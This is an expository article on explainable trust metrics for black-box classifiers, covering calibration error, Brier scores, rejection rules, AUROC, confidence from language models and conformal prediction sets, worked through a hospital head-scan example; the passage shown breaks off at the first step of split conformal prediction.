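# Explainable statistical trust metrics for black-box AI classifiers in safety-critical decisions

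## What a trust metric says about a single decision

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a brain scan to "bleed" or "no bleed". Most current classifiers learn the task from examples and store what they learn as numerical settings that nobody can read as reasoning. Vendors often keep even those settings secret. Such a system is a black-box classifier to the person who has to act on its output. A trust metric is a statistic attached to a single output that indicates how far someone can rely on that output. It may be a number, a list of classes that remain plausible, or a warning flag.

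Suppose a hospital buys a classifier to look for bleeding in head scans. The staff test it on 1,000 past scans whose diagnoses they know, and it gets 900 right. It then outputs "no bleed" for a new patient, and the doctor has to decide whether to believe it.

A classifier that is right on 90% of 1,000 scans can be much more or less reliable on a particular kind of scan. Suppose 800 of the scans were sharp and 200 were blurred because the patient had moved, and the classifier got 40 of the sharp ones and 60 of the blurred ones wrong. Its error rate is then 5% on sharp scans and 30% on blurred ones, although it is 10% overall. Or suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients had a bleed. A program that output "no bleed" every time would also be right on 900 scans, but it would miss every bleed.

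Real risk scores have the same problem. The Framingham score for heart disease is accurate overall but may underestimate early disease in some women (Myers, Ng and colleagues, 2020, *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*). One can still apply the overall error rate to every case, which *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) calls the naïve approach.

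A better metric covers only cases that resemble the patient's, but it still describes a group. If the doctor reads "95% reliable" and the output turns out wrong, the number may still have been correct, because one in twenty such outputs should be wrong. Kläs (2018) makes the general point in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* that uncertainty estimates, unlike single outputs, can be checked only across many cases. Some metrics give no error rate and only rank cases from most to least doubtful.

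### What an outsider can get at

The metrics the hospital can compute depend on what the vendor lets it see. The developer fits the classifier to training data, which consists of examples with known answers. For a new input, the classifier computes one number per class and outputs the class with the largest number (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026, *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*). These numbers, which are normally positive and add up to one, are the class probabilities, and the largest is the confidence score. For the doctor's patient, they might be 0.93 for "no bleed" and 0.07 for "bleed". This procedure does not guarantee that 93% of outputs with a score of 0.93 are correct.

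Measuring how often they are right requires calibration data, which are labelled cases held back from training by the developer and used to set a metric's scale or threshold. The hospital's own 1,000 scans could serve as calibration data. They would no longer work well under distribution shift, when the cases in use differ from those used to train and test the classifier. This could happen if the hospital replaced its scanner.

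| What the outsider has | Metrics this allows | For the doctor's patient |
|---|---|---|
| The label only | Error rates for named groups of cases; agreement with a second classifier | "No bleed", and a 5% error rate on sharp scans |
| Class probabilities | Confidence score, spread of the probabilities; with calibration data, prediction sets | 0.93 |
| Training data | Distance from the new case to known cases | How unusual this scan is |
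| The right to query again | Stability of the output when the input changes slightly | Whether "no bleed" survives a small rotation |

An outsider may have one of these permissions or several, and the terms for them are not used consistently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as designing inputs, querying the system and analysing the outputs. It lists sampling probabilities under "grey-box" access, whereas Khokhar and colleagues treat class probabilities as part of what a black box supplies.

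Of the nine metrics that Khokhar and colleagues describe, only two work from the class probabilities alone. The other seven use training data, either to set the metric up or to look for similar cases. This requirement is hard to meet in medicine because privacy rules usually keep a clinical model's training data from its users, as Myers and colleagues note. Their own metric needs only summary statistics. *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* (Le, Paschali and colleagues, 2026) reports that some commercial radiology tools don't provide even the probabilities, only a yes or a no.

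*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) studies a case between a bare label and a full probability, in which the probability stays hidden but the user can choose a threshold and learn whether the probability exceeds it. Ten such questions about the same patient, each halving the remaining range, would narrow the probability to a range of about a thousandth. The paper proves that one question per patient is enough to estimate, over many patients, how far the hidden probabilities differ from observed frequencies. This requires more data than when the probabilities are visible. By the paper's error bounds, cutting the squared error tenfold takes about 300 times as many cases, compared with about 30 times when the probabilities are visible. The result describes the classifier as a whole, so the doctor still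 lacks a number for her patient.

Querying a classifier repeatedly about the same case looks promising, but has so far shown limited benefits. Le and colleagues fed a classifier 18 altered copies of each scan (rotated, blurred, noisier and so on) and used around 2,000 labelled scans to learn how much weight to give each copy. The average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency fell from 0.239 to 0.109 for clots in the lung and from 0.051 to 0.029 for bleeding in the head, but the classifiers became no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. The models were the team's own, treated as black boxes, rather than commercial products.

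An output's stability under small changes to the input might still help identify errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested this with six mild alterations across 201 evaluations. On clean images, the stability score identified errors less well than the plain confidence score in every family of models, and for one family it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Their explanation is that a small change can flip the label only if the original gap between the two highest raw scores was at most √2 times the distance the change moved the scores, and the original output already contains that gap. Stability did add information where confidence was misleading, as with some noisy images and with images that an attacker had altered.

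### Where the error comes from

Kläs, at the Fraunhofer institute for software engineering, sorts the causes of wrong outputs into three layers. The innermost is model fit, which covers the errors a classifier makes on good inputs of the intended kind because the training data were limited or the classes overlap. The next is input quality, which covers problems such as poor light or a blurred scan. The outermost is use outside the intended scope. A sign recogniser tested on German roads is outside its scope when someone drives the car in the United States. It can also end up outside its scope in Germany as the signs there change. Germany introduced, changed or retired more than 40 traffic signs in 2017 alone.

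These are separate worries for the doctor. The bleed may be too faint for this classifier, the patient may have moved during the scan, or the patient may be a child when all 1,000 test scans came from adults. Jöckel and colleagues observe that an overall error rate reflects only the first worry, model fit. The confidence score may miss the second because training tends to discard information that doesn't help the classifier recognise anything, such as an image's low resolution, even if it would help predict an error. This is a reason to use metrics that take in such conditions from outside the classifier, as Fraunhofer's uncertainty wrapper does.

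A second way of dividing uncertainty is more common in machine learning. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data, like the toss of a coin, and epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more data should reduce. The usual formula starts from several models that all fit the training data. Its total is the entropy (a measure of spread, in bits) of their averaged prediction, and it splits like this:

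total = average entropy of each model's own prediction + disagreement between the models

Suppose only two models remain consistent with the data. If both give the patient a 0.5 chance of a bleed, the total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it counts as randomness. If one gives 0 and the other 1, the average and the total are still 0.5 and one bit, but all of the uncertainty is disagreement between the models. A doctor who sees only "0.5" cannot tell these cases apart, even though another thousand training scans might resolve the disagreement but would do little to reduce the randomness.

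The split between randomness and lack of knowledge is less reliable than the formula suggests. *Position* (2025) describes a case much like the one with two opposed models, where lack of knowledge is at its maximum when measured by disagreement but close to zero under another published definition, which looks at how many models remain possible. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that even a coin toss stops being random once someone knows the coin's full physical state, so whether uncertainty counts as randomness depends on the chosen model of analysis. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), the disagreement term only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, and the estimate can be far off. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the standard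 measure is inconsistent with defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that can be reduced. Most metrics report a total anyway, according to Khokhar and colleagues. The Fraunhofer layers are cruder, but each identifies something a doctor could check.

### Risk, metric, trustworthiness and trust

A trust metric concerns how sound a prediction about a patient is, while the predicted risk is the prediction itself. The two are easy to confuse in a yes-or-no task, where a 0.07 risk of a bleed becomes the label "no bleed" with a confidence score of 0.93.

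*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses CRASH, a calculator for head injuries, to illustrate the difference between uncertainty about a patient's risk and uncertainty about the outcome. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, CRASH estimates a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. Every value in that range is a high risk. If the interval ran from 0.081 to 0.891, the same estimate would be a poor basis for any decision. Even if the risk were exactly 0.59, the patient's outcome would still be uncertain, because 41 in 100 such patients would avoid both death and severe disability in that period.

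In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) built five models from the same 6,087 patients with a suspected clot in the leg. Three of the models separated patients with and without a clot equally well. For one patient, those three gave risks of 0.028, 0.012 and 0.011, and the study's threshold for classing someone as having a clot was 0.02. The patient's label therefore depended on the choice of model, and a reader could not tell this from any one of the three figures.

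*Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports both predicted risk and certainty for coronary artery disease. Among 40 test patients classed as low risk, 12 carried a low-certainty flag, and 7 of those 12 had the disease, compared with 2 of the 28 without the flag. The predicted risk already conveyed much of this warning, since it averaged 0.48 for the flagged patients and 0.13 for the rest. With only 12 flagged patients, the true disease rate among them could also lie anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81.

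Trustworthiness is a property of the whole system. Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models. Reliability, Competence, and Confidence in Decision-Making*, distinguish "A trusts B to do X", which describes the user, from "B is trustworthy to do X", which describes the model. They call a model trustworthy for a class of decisions if no other model would yield a better expected result, and they prove that ranking cases correctly is enough, even when the probabilities are wrong. But the proof assumes that each model is used with its best possible cut-off, so it does not cover a doctor who takes a probability of 0.93 at face value.

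A per-case number leaves out much of what makes a system trustworthy. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) identifies four places where an analysis can fail: the data may not fit the real goal, the mathematical problem may not fit the data, the algorithm may not solve the problem, and the code may not carry out the algorithm. If the hospital took its 1,000 diagnoses from careless reports, every metric built on them would be wrong but look normal.

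Trust is the operator's attitude toward the classifier. A doctor, for example, can trust a system more or less than its performance warrants. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the classifier when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

### What makes a metric explainable

Here, a trust metric is explainable if someone can tell the operator which data the number came from and what would change it. For example, they might say, "The classifier got 60 of our 200 blurred scans wrong, this scan is blurred, and a sharp repeat would put the patient in a group where the classifier's error rate is 5%." A score of 0.93 alone doesn't meet this definition, because nobody can trace it to particular cases.

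Requiring an explainable trust metric is a smaller demand than requiring an explainable classifier. *Trust me if you can*, a survey of programs that predict how cancers respond to drugs, distinguishes reliability, how much one can trust a single prediction, from interpretability, how well a person can understand a model's decisions. An explainable metric lets the doctor inspect the reliability figure, but it does not show why the classifier's output was "no bleed".

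### Why engineers prefer a rejected output

A system can use a trust metric to withhold outputs that score badly. Khokhar and colleagues, whose SPROUT monitor combines several metrics into one accept-or-reject flag, justify this with an argument from older safety engineering: designers can plan for a missing output because it is visible at once, whereas a wrong output looks just like a right one and passes into the rest of the system unnoticed.

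Suppose a monitor rejects the classifier's output for 150 of the hospital's 1,000 scans, and 70 of those outputs are wrong and 80 are right. Of the 850 outputs it accepts, 30 are wrong, so the error rate is about 3.5% among accepted outputs, compared with 10% for all scans. The monitor lowers the rate by rejecting outputs, without correcting any. It also discards 80 correct outputs, and the doctors must read all 150 rejected scans without the classifier's help.

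Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens after a rejection. A car that cannot classify a traffic light may have time to try again or brake. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers have to provide another way to continue the flight.

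## The classifier's own confidence and how its quality is measured

The easiest trust metrics to obtain come from numbers the classifier has already computed. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the class probabilities for one case, three common scores are:

confidence score = largest p

top-two gap = largest p − second-largest p

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A high confidence score or a large top-two gap suggests that an output is safe, while high entropy suggests that it is doubtful, because the probability is spread over several classes. For the doctor's patient, whose probabilities were 0.93 and 0.07, the top-two gap is 0.86 and the entropy is 0.37 bits.

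With only two classes, the confidence score, entropy and top-two gap all rank cases in the same order, so it makes no difference which one the hospital uses to decide what to reject. With more classes, the rankings can differ. Suppose a classifier with the classes "no bleed", "bleed" and "tumour" gives one patient 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The first output is safer by confidence score and by entropy, but much less safe by top-two gap (0.01 against 0.22), because its two highest values are nearly equal.

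### Changing the numbers without changing the order

The classifier computes the class probabilities from raw scores, one per class. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the raw scores, the probability of class j is:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …)

T is the temperature, which normally equals 1. Many classifiers are overconfident at that setting. Temperature scaling corrects this by choosing the T that makes the probabilities fit the calibration data best. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. With T = 2, the patient's 0.93 becomes 0.78. The label stays the same, because the largest raw score is still the largest after dividing by T. An outsider who sees all the class probabilities can also apply temperature scaling, using the logarithms of those probabilities as raw scores.

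With two classes, temperature scaling can't change the order of the cases by confidence either. Confidence depends only on the difference between the two raw scores, and scaling divides every difference by the same number, T. If the hospital rejected scans below 0.93 before scaling, it could reject the same scans afterwards by lowering the threshold to 0.78.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature T can change which of two cases has the higher confidence score. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give an example where one case has raw scores of (−2, −3, −3) and another has (0, −0.1, −3). At T = 1 the first case has the higher confidence score, 0.576 against 0.512. At T = 3 the second does, 0.428 against 0.411. They argue that such swaps need an unusual match between the raw scores and will be rare.

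Other recalibration methods also work on the finished score. Platt scaling passes it through a smooth rising curve, which preserves the order of the scores exactly. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function, which can give neighbouring scores the same value. Histogram binning replaces every score in a range with one value. Because this loses the order within the range, Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it to decide what to reject.

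### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. To compute it, one sorts the decisions into bins by confidence score, takes the difference between the average score and the share of right decisions in each bin, and averages the differences:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of all decisions in the bin) × |average score − share right|

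Suppose the classifier marked 100 of the hospital's 1,000 decisions as 95% certain, and 85 of those were right. The gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.10. If the other 900 decisions were perfectly calibrated, the overall calibration error would be only 0.01, because the bin holds a tenth of the decisions. So the overall error can be small even when the classifier is seriously overconfident in the decisions people are most inclined to accept.

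The calibration error also depends on how the scores are binned. For example, a classifier might give 50 decisions a score of 0.82, of which 49 are right, and another 50 a score of 0.98, of which 41 are right. A single bin from 0.8 to 1.0 has an average score of 0.90 and 90% right decisions, so the calibration error is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.9 raises it to 0.16. Very narrow bins can make the error too high. If every bin held a single decision, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.90 would have a calibration error of about 0.18, because each bin would be either 0% or 100% right. Two calibration errors are comparable only if the bins are alike and hold enough decisions.

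The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If one groups the decisions by their exact score, it splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − separation + base uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared difference between each group's score and its share of right decisions. Separation is the average squared difference between each group's share of right decisions and the overall share. Base uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall share of right decisions, and no metric can change it.

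The hospital's classifier was right on 900 of 1,000 scans, so its base uncertainty is 0.09. If the hospital attached a score of 0.90 to every output, miscalibration and separation would both be zero and the Brier score would be 0.09. But the classifier was right on 95% of the 800 sharp scans and 70% of the 200 blurred ones. If the hospital instead attached a score of 0.95 to outputs for sharp scans and 0.70 to outputs for blurred ones, miscalibration would still be zero, separation would rise to 0.01, and the Brier score would improve to 0.08.

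### Counting what a rejection rule gains and costs

A metric's calibration is a poor guide to whether the hospital can use it to find the errors. Testing that means choosing a threshold, rejecting the decisions that fail it, and counting the errors among them. Suppose a metric rejects 150 of the 1,000 decisions, and 80 of those 150 are wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 830 | 20 | 850 |
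| Rejected | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| All | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The acceptance rate is 85%. Of the 850 accepted decisions, 20 are wrong, so the error rate among them is 2.4%, down from 10% overall. The metric filters out 80% of the errors, but the hospital also loses 70 of the 900 correct decisions, or 7.8%.

For comparison, rejecting 150 scans at random would catch about 15 errors and leave the error rate at 10%. A perfect metric would catch all 100 errors and also reject 50 correct decisions to fill the quota. The monitor described earlier, which also rejected 150 scans, caught 70 errors and left an accepted error rate of 3.5%. It caught only ten fewer errors than this metric, which is weak evidence that this metric is better. With only 20 errors among the 850 accepted decisions, this metric's true accepted error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 3.6%.

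The count also does not distinguish false alarms from missed bleeds, and a hospital would want to know which the remaining 20 errors were before accepting 2.4% as good.

### Measuring ranking over all thresholds

A different threshold would give a different table. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct decisions lost as the threshold changes. The worked example is one point on this curve, with 80% of errors caught and 7.8% of correct decisions lost. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has a better metric value than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

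The table compares calibration and ranking for four made-up scores on the same 1,000 scans, with one bin for each distinct value. Nobody could build the last score without knowing the answers, but it shows how much the two measures can differ.

| Score attached to each output | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 always | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 if sharp, 0.70 if blurred | 0 | 0.080 | 0.72 |
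| 0.99 if sharp, 0.98 if blurred | 0.088 | 0.097 | 0.72 |
| 0.60 if right, 0.50 if wrong | 0.410 | 0.169 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.90 for every scan is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which scans to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about constant confidence. The last score has the worst calibration error and Brier score, yet a threshold of 0.55 would catch every error without flagging any correct classifications.

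Real models show both patterns. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares the confidence number that Qwen2-VL writes in its answer with a confidence signal from its internal probabilities, using the same clean images. The two calibration plots look identical because the model is nearly always right and both signals are nearly always high. But the AUROC for detecting errors is 0.49 for the written number and 0.92 for the internal signal. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), language models' output probabilities on classification tasks separated right from wrong answers well but had a high calibration error.

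AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no hospital would choose. The risk-coverage curve is more relevant in practice. It plots the accepted error rate against the acceptance rate, and the worked example is the point with a 2.4% error rate and 85% acceptance. A smaller area under the curve is better, but the area also depends on the classifier's accuracy. For a classifier that is wrong on 10% of cases, random rejection gives an area of 0.10 and a perfect ranking gives about 0.005. Both figures are higher for a less accurate classifier. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) therefore rescales the area so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is random rejection. In its task, identifying molecules from mass spectra, the confidence score reached 0.37 and a top-two gap computed from raw scores reached 0.44.

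The two areas can rank metrics differently. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports one comparison on medical exam questions in which the metric with the highest AUROC, 0.704, had a risk-coverage area of 0.205, while another with an AUROC of 0.703 had a better (lower) area of 0.199. If a hospital already knows how many scans its doctors can read, or how many errors it can tolerate, the error rate among accepted cases at that limit is more useful than either area.

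### How far a real classifier falls short of an ideal one

An ideal metric would accept every right decision before any wrong one. The hospital could then accept up to 900 scans without error. If it accepted 950, at least 50 would be wrong, so accuracy could be at most 900/950, or 94.7%. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a real classifier falls below this ceiling at each acceptance rate. For the metric that accepts 850 scans with 20 errors, the shortfall is 2.4 percentage points.

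They trace the shortfall to five sources:

| Source | What it could be in the hospital | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the answers | The scan doesn't contain enough information for anyone to be sure | Nothing removes it, but repeated expert readings measure it |
| A limited model | The classifier is too simple to recognise faint bleeds | A larger or better-trained model |
| Ranking errors | Wrong outputs have higher scores than right ones | Scores that use new information about the case |
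| Too few test cases | The 1,000 scans happen to be easy ones | More cases; halving this term takes four times as many |
| Imperfect training and distribution shift | The hospital replaces its scanner | Better training, or retraining on the new scans |

Rabanser and Papernot present the five terms as an error budget whose sum is at least as large as the shortfall, but under their definitions the sum can be smaller. This can happen with a classifier that outputs "bleed" for every scan, when half the scans are ambiguous, with a 60% chance of a bleed, and the other half clearly show none. The classifier is right 30% of the time, so an ideal ordering under their ceiling would accept 30% of the scans without error. A bad metric could accept 30% of the scans, all from the clear half, and be wrong every time, for a shortfall of 100 points. The noise and model terms, computed on the accepted scans,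 are both zero, and the ranking term is 60 points. With unlimited test data and no shift, the five terms therefore add up to only 60 points. They are still a good checklist of what can cause a shortfall.

The experiments measure the shortfall directly, so they don't rely on the inequality. On artificial data and on photographs, the shortfall was larger for simpler models and for images whose labels people disagreed about. It also grew as the researchers corrupted the images more severely. A classifier that detects cancer in tissue slides had a larger shortfall on slides from a different hospital.

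The most relevant experiment for a trust metric compared ways of scoring the same kinds of network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling lowered the calibration error for all three networks but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall the most, because the average ranked the images differently. A preliminary test with the language model Gemma 3 had the same outcome on multiple-choice questions. The area of the shortfall fell from 0.107 to 0.082 when the model grew from 4 to 12 billion parameters. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. This difference is hard to interpret because the split relied on agreement between people and language models, and a question on which they disagree may be difficult rather than noisy.

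The hospital can't train the vendor's classifier five times, but it can use information that the confidence score lacks, such as whether the scan is blurred. Adding such information is more likely to improve the ranking than any rescaling of the 0.93.

### Does a trustworthy classifier have to be calibrated?

Vashistha and Farahi argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy AI, although many researchers treat it as a requirement. Their proof favours correct ranking over correct probabilities. They also simulated 400 data sets of 15,000 cases to compare three classifiers. One used the true probabilities, one ranked the cases correctly but had the wrong probabilities, and one was well calibrated but deliberately poor. When each classifier used its best cut-off, the correctly ranked one did about as well as the one with the true probabilities, and the calibrated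 one did consistently worse.

The second half of their claim is hard to dispute, since a score of 0.90 for every scan already shows that calibration isn't sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on who chooses the cut-off. Their own formula for the best cut-off on the true probability, when only errors carry a cost, simplifies to this:

cut-off = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed bleed)

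If a missed bleed is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%. The classifier's output for the doctor's patient is "no bleed" with a confidence score of 0.93, which implies a 7% risk of a bleed, so the doctor should still treat the scan as a possible bleed. This decision relies on the predicted risk being accurate. If only 2% of such patients have a bleed, the same rule leads to the wrong decision.

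A doctor who weighs the classifier's confidence against one patient's circumstances needs that number to be calibrated, but an engineer who sets one fixed threshold doesn't, because the engineer can use calibration data to choose it. Most of the disagreement goes away once one specifies which of these two uses a metric is for.

A stricter form of calibration, called multicalibration, can also improve the ranking. The constant score of 0.90 is calibrated over all scans but not over the blurred ones, where only 70% of outputs are right. Multicalibration requires scores to match accuracy within many such groups at once. According to a result that Rabanser and Papernot adapt from earlier work, if a model is multicalibrated over a rich enough set of groups, no other predictor built on the same information can forecast its errors much better. Multicalibration is difficult to check because every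 group needs enough labelled cases.

### An early attempt at a single trust score

In 2020, researchers at the University of Waterloo and the company DarwinAI tried to put confidence and correctness into one number. Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, started from the idea that people distrust someone who is confidently wrong and also someone who is right but hesitant. Their "question-answer trust" for a single answer with confidence C is:

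trust = C^α if the answer is right, and (1 − C)^β if it is wrong

The exponents α and β set how strongly the formula rewards justified confidence and penalises misplaced confidence, and the researchers set both to 1. An output of "no bleed" with a confidence of 0.93 would then score 0.93 if the patient had no bleed and 0.07 if she had one. The distribution of these scores for one class is its "trust density". The average scores for all the classes form the "trust spectrum", and the overall average is the NetTrustScore.

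The formula requires the true answer, so the doctor can't use it for a new patient. It can only be used to grade a classifier once the true answers are known. Wong and colleagues graded four image-recognition networks on 2,500 photographs. The NetTrustScore ranged from 0.713 to 0.776 and ranked the networks in the same order as accuracy. ResNet-50 had the highest score and the highest accuracy, 75.6%, but it was also the most confident of the four when it was wrong.

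The score also rewards overconfidence when both exponents are 1. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.90 scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it always reported 1.00, it would score 0.90. The Brier score, where lower is better, doesn't have this flaw. It is 0.09 when the classifier reports 0.90 and 0.10 when it reports 1.00. This probably explains why, in Vashistha and Farahi's simulation, the NetTrustScore put the correctly ranked but miscalibrated classifier above the one that used the true probabilities.

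### When the model returns only text

People increasingly use language models as classifiers by giving them a scan or case description and asking them to choose from a list. Many return only text, without class probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes two ways to get a confidence score from such models. The user can ask the model to state its confidence, which takes one query, or ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree, which takes one query per repeat.

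Stated confidence is often badly calibrated, but its calibration is easy to repair. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence on 1,953 answers from seven language models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to questions from 20 difficult benchmarks. Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.299 to 0.034 but left the AUROC at 0.610, not far above chance. Isotonic regression cut the error further, to 0.009, and raised the AUROC slightly to 0.644, possibly because it turned some wrongly ordered values into ties. After either repair, the confidence values would be well calibrated but still give users little help in finding the wrong answers.

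Individual results vary considerably around the averages. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.751 for the stated confidence of a Gemini model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It also finds that stated confidence tends to be more informative where the model is more accurate, though with only six combinations of model and task, this could be chance.

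Newer models are not clearly better at ranking their successes above their failures by confidence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, which carried out multi-step tasks and then rated their own confidence. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Ranking generally improved on a set of customer-service tasks but not on a set of general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. These are not classification tasks, and the customer-service set had only 26 tasks, but the result fits the pattern that calibration is easier to improve than ranking.

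#### A test on brain scans

Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, tested stated confidence in a setting close to the hospital's. They showed eight openly available models single slices of brain MRI scans and asked whether each slice showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. Of the slices, 1,206 came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers. The researchers then looked for a confidence threshold above which a hospital could accept a model's answers, referring the remaining slices to a clinician.

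On the glioma patients, no threshold brought any model's error rate on accepted slices to 5% or less. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could accept 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could accept more than 2.5%. The researchers chose each threshold after seeing the right answers, which favours the models, so the failure at 5% is strong evidence against relying on their confidence scores. Temperature scaling couldn't have helped, because rescaling the scores doesn't change which slices a threshold can accept.

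The stated confidence depended mostly on which answer the model gave. Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumour and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. For "no tumour", its average confidence was 0.905 whether the answer was right or wrong. A threshold on such a score does little more than accept one answer and reject the other. Accepting every "tumour" answer from this model kept 51.9% of the slices at an error rate of at most 20%, while the best confidence threshold kept 48.3%.

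A rule like that fails when the mix of patients changes. About 70% of the glioma slices showed an abnormality, and 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "tumour" answers were wrong. If only 10% of slices showed one and the model were otherwise just as good, 81% of its "tumour" answers would be wrong, though its confidence would be just as high. For all eight models, the correlation between confidence and correctness had opposite signs in the glioma patients and the healthy volunteers. A hospital that checked the threshold on one group could be badly misled about the other.

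The 5% result calls for caution. The correct answers came from outlines drawn on several types of scan together, and some abnormalities may be invisible on the single slice that the model saw. When the researchers kept only large lesions and clearly unaffected slices, four models still failed at 5%, but nobody re-read the images. The models are also fairly small, with 3 to 27 billion parameters. None was more than 66.3% accurate on the glioma slices, and poor accuracy limits how well a metric can perform.

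#### Asking again and counting agreement

Repeating a question measures a model's confidence somewhat better than asking the model to state its confidence. Wang and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter model each question eight times. On MedQA, the share of answers that agreed had an AUROC of 0.677 and the entropy of the answers had an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.585 for stated confidence.

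Agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, though. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, or 59% of the MedQA questions, and the unanimous answer was wrong on 100 of them. Since eight out of eight is the strictest threshold, no rule based on this agreement alone could get the error rate among accepted answers below 13.4%. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

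Letting the answers influence one another makes this worse. The system Wang and colleagues studied shows the model its earlier answers and retrieved documents, then prompts it again until all eight answers match or eight rounds have passed. By the end, the answers to nearly every question are unanimous, and the AUROC of the final agreement is 0.512.

They also tried to overturn the unanimous answers by retrieving documents that argued against them and asking the model again. The majority answer changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers, depending on the set of questions, and for 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without giving it any documents changed none of the answers on MedQA, so the changes depended on the documents. A changed answer is a useful warning sign, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

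Agreement did even worse on harder material. Hayes and colleagues sampled repeated answers from Llama-3.1-8B on their difficult benchmarks and found that methods based on agreement stayed near chance, even with more samples. The same methods worked as expected on easy questions with short answers.

#### Training a second model to do the scoring

A separate model can also estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Hayes and colleagues trained one on questions, answers and whether each answer was right. On the same 1,953 answers, its AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.610 for stated confidence. It requires only the text of the question and answer and any images, so it works with a black box. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 on 13 models whose answers were not in its training data.

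The scorer's outputs still need local calibration. On four of the unseen models, the calibration error was between 0.21 and 0.30, and Platt scaling with 100 labelled answers reduced it to about 0.07 or 0.08. Some of the scorer's ranking ability also came from inputs that identified each question's benchmark and the model that answered it. A patient's scan has no benchmark name, and without these two inputs the AUROC fell to 0.813.

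## Prediction sets with a stated error rate

Recalibrating a confidence score usually improves it but does not guarantee how often the outputs will be right. Conformal prediction provides such a guarantee by outputting a set of classes, called a prediction set, instead of a single label. The user chooses an error rate, say 10%, and the prediction sets contain the true class at least 90% of the time. Gammerman, Vovk and their research group developed the method in the 1990s (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025, *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*).

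### Building a set

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs only class probabilities and calibration data. Suppose the hospital has a classifier with the classes "no bleed", "bleed" and "tumour", and 99 labelled scans that the developer did not use for training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) set out the procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*:

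1. Give each calibration scan a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. A high score means the classifier did badly.
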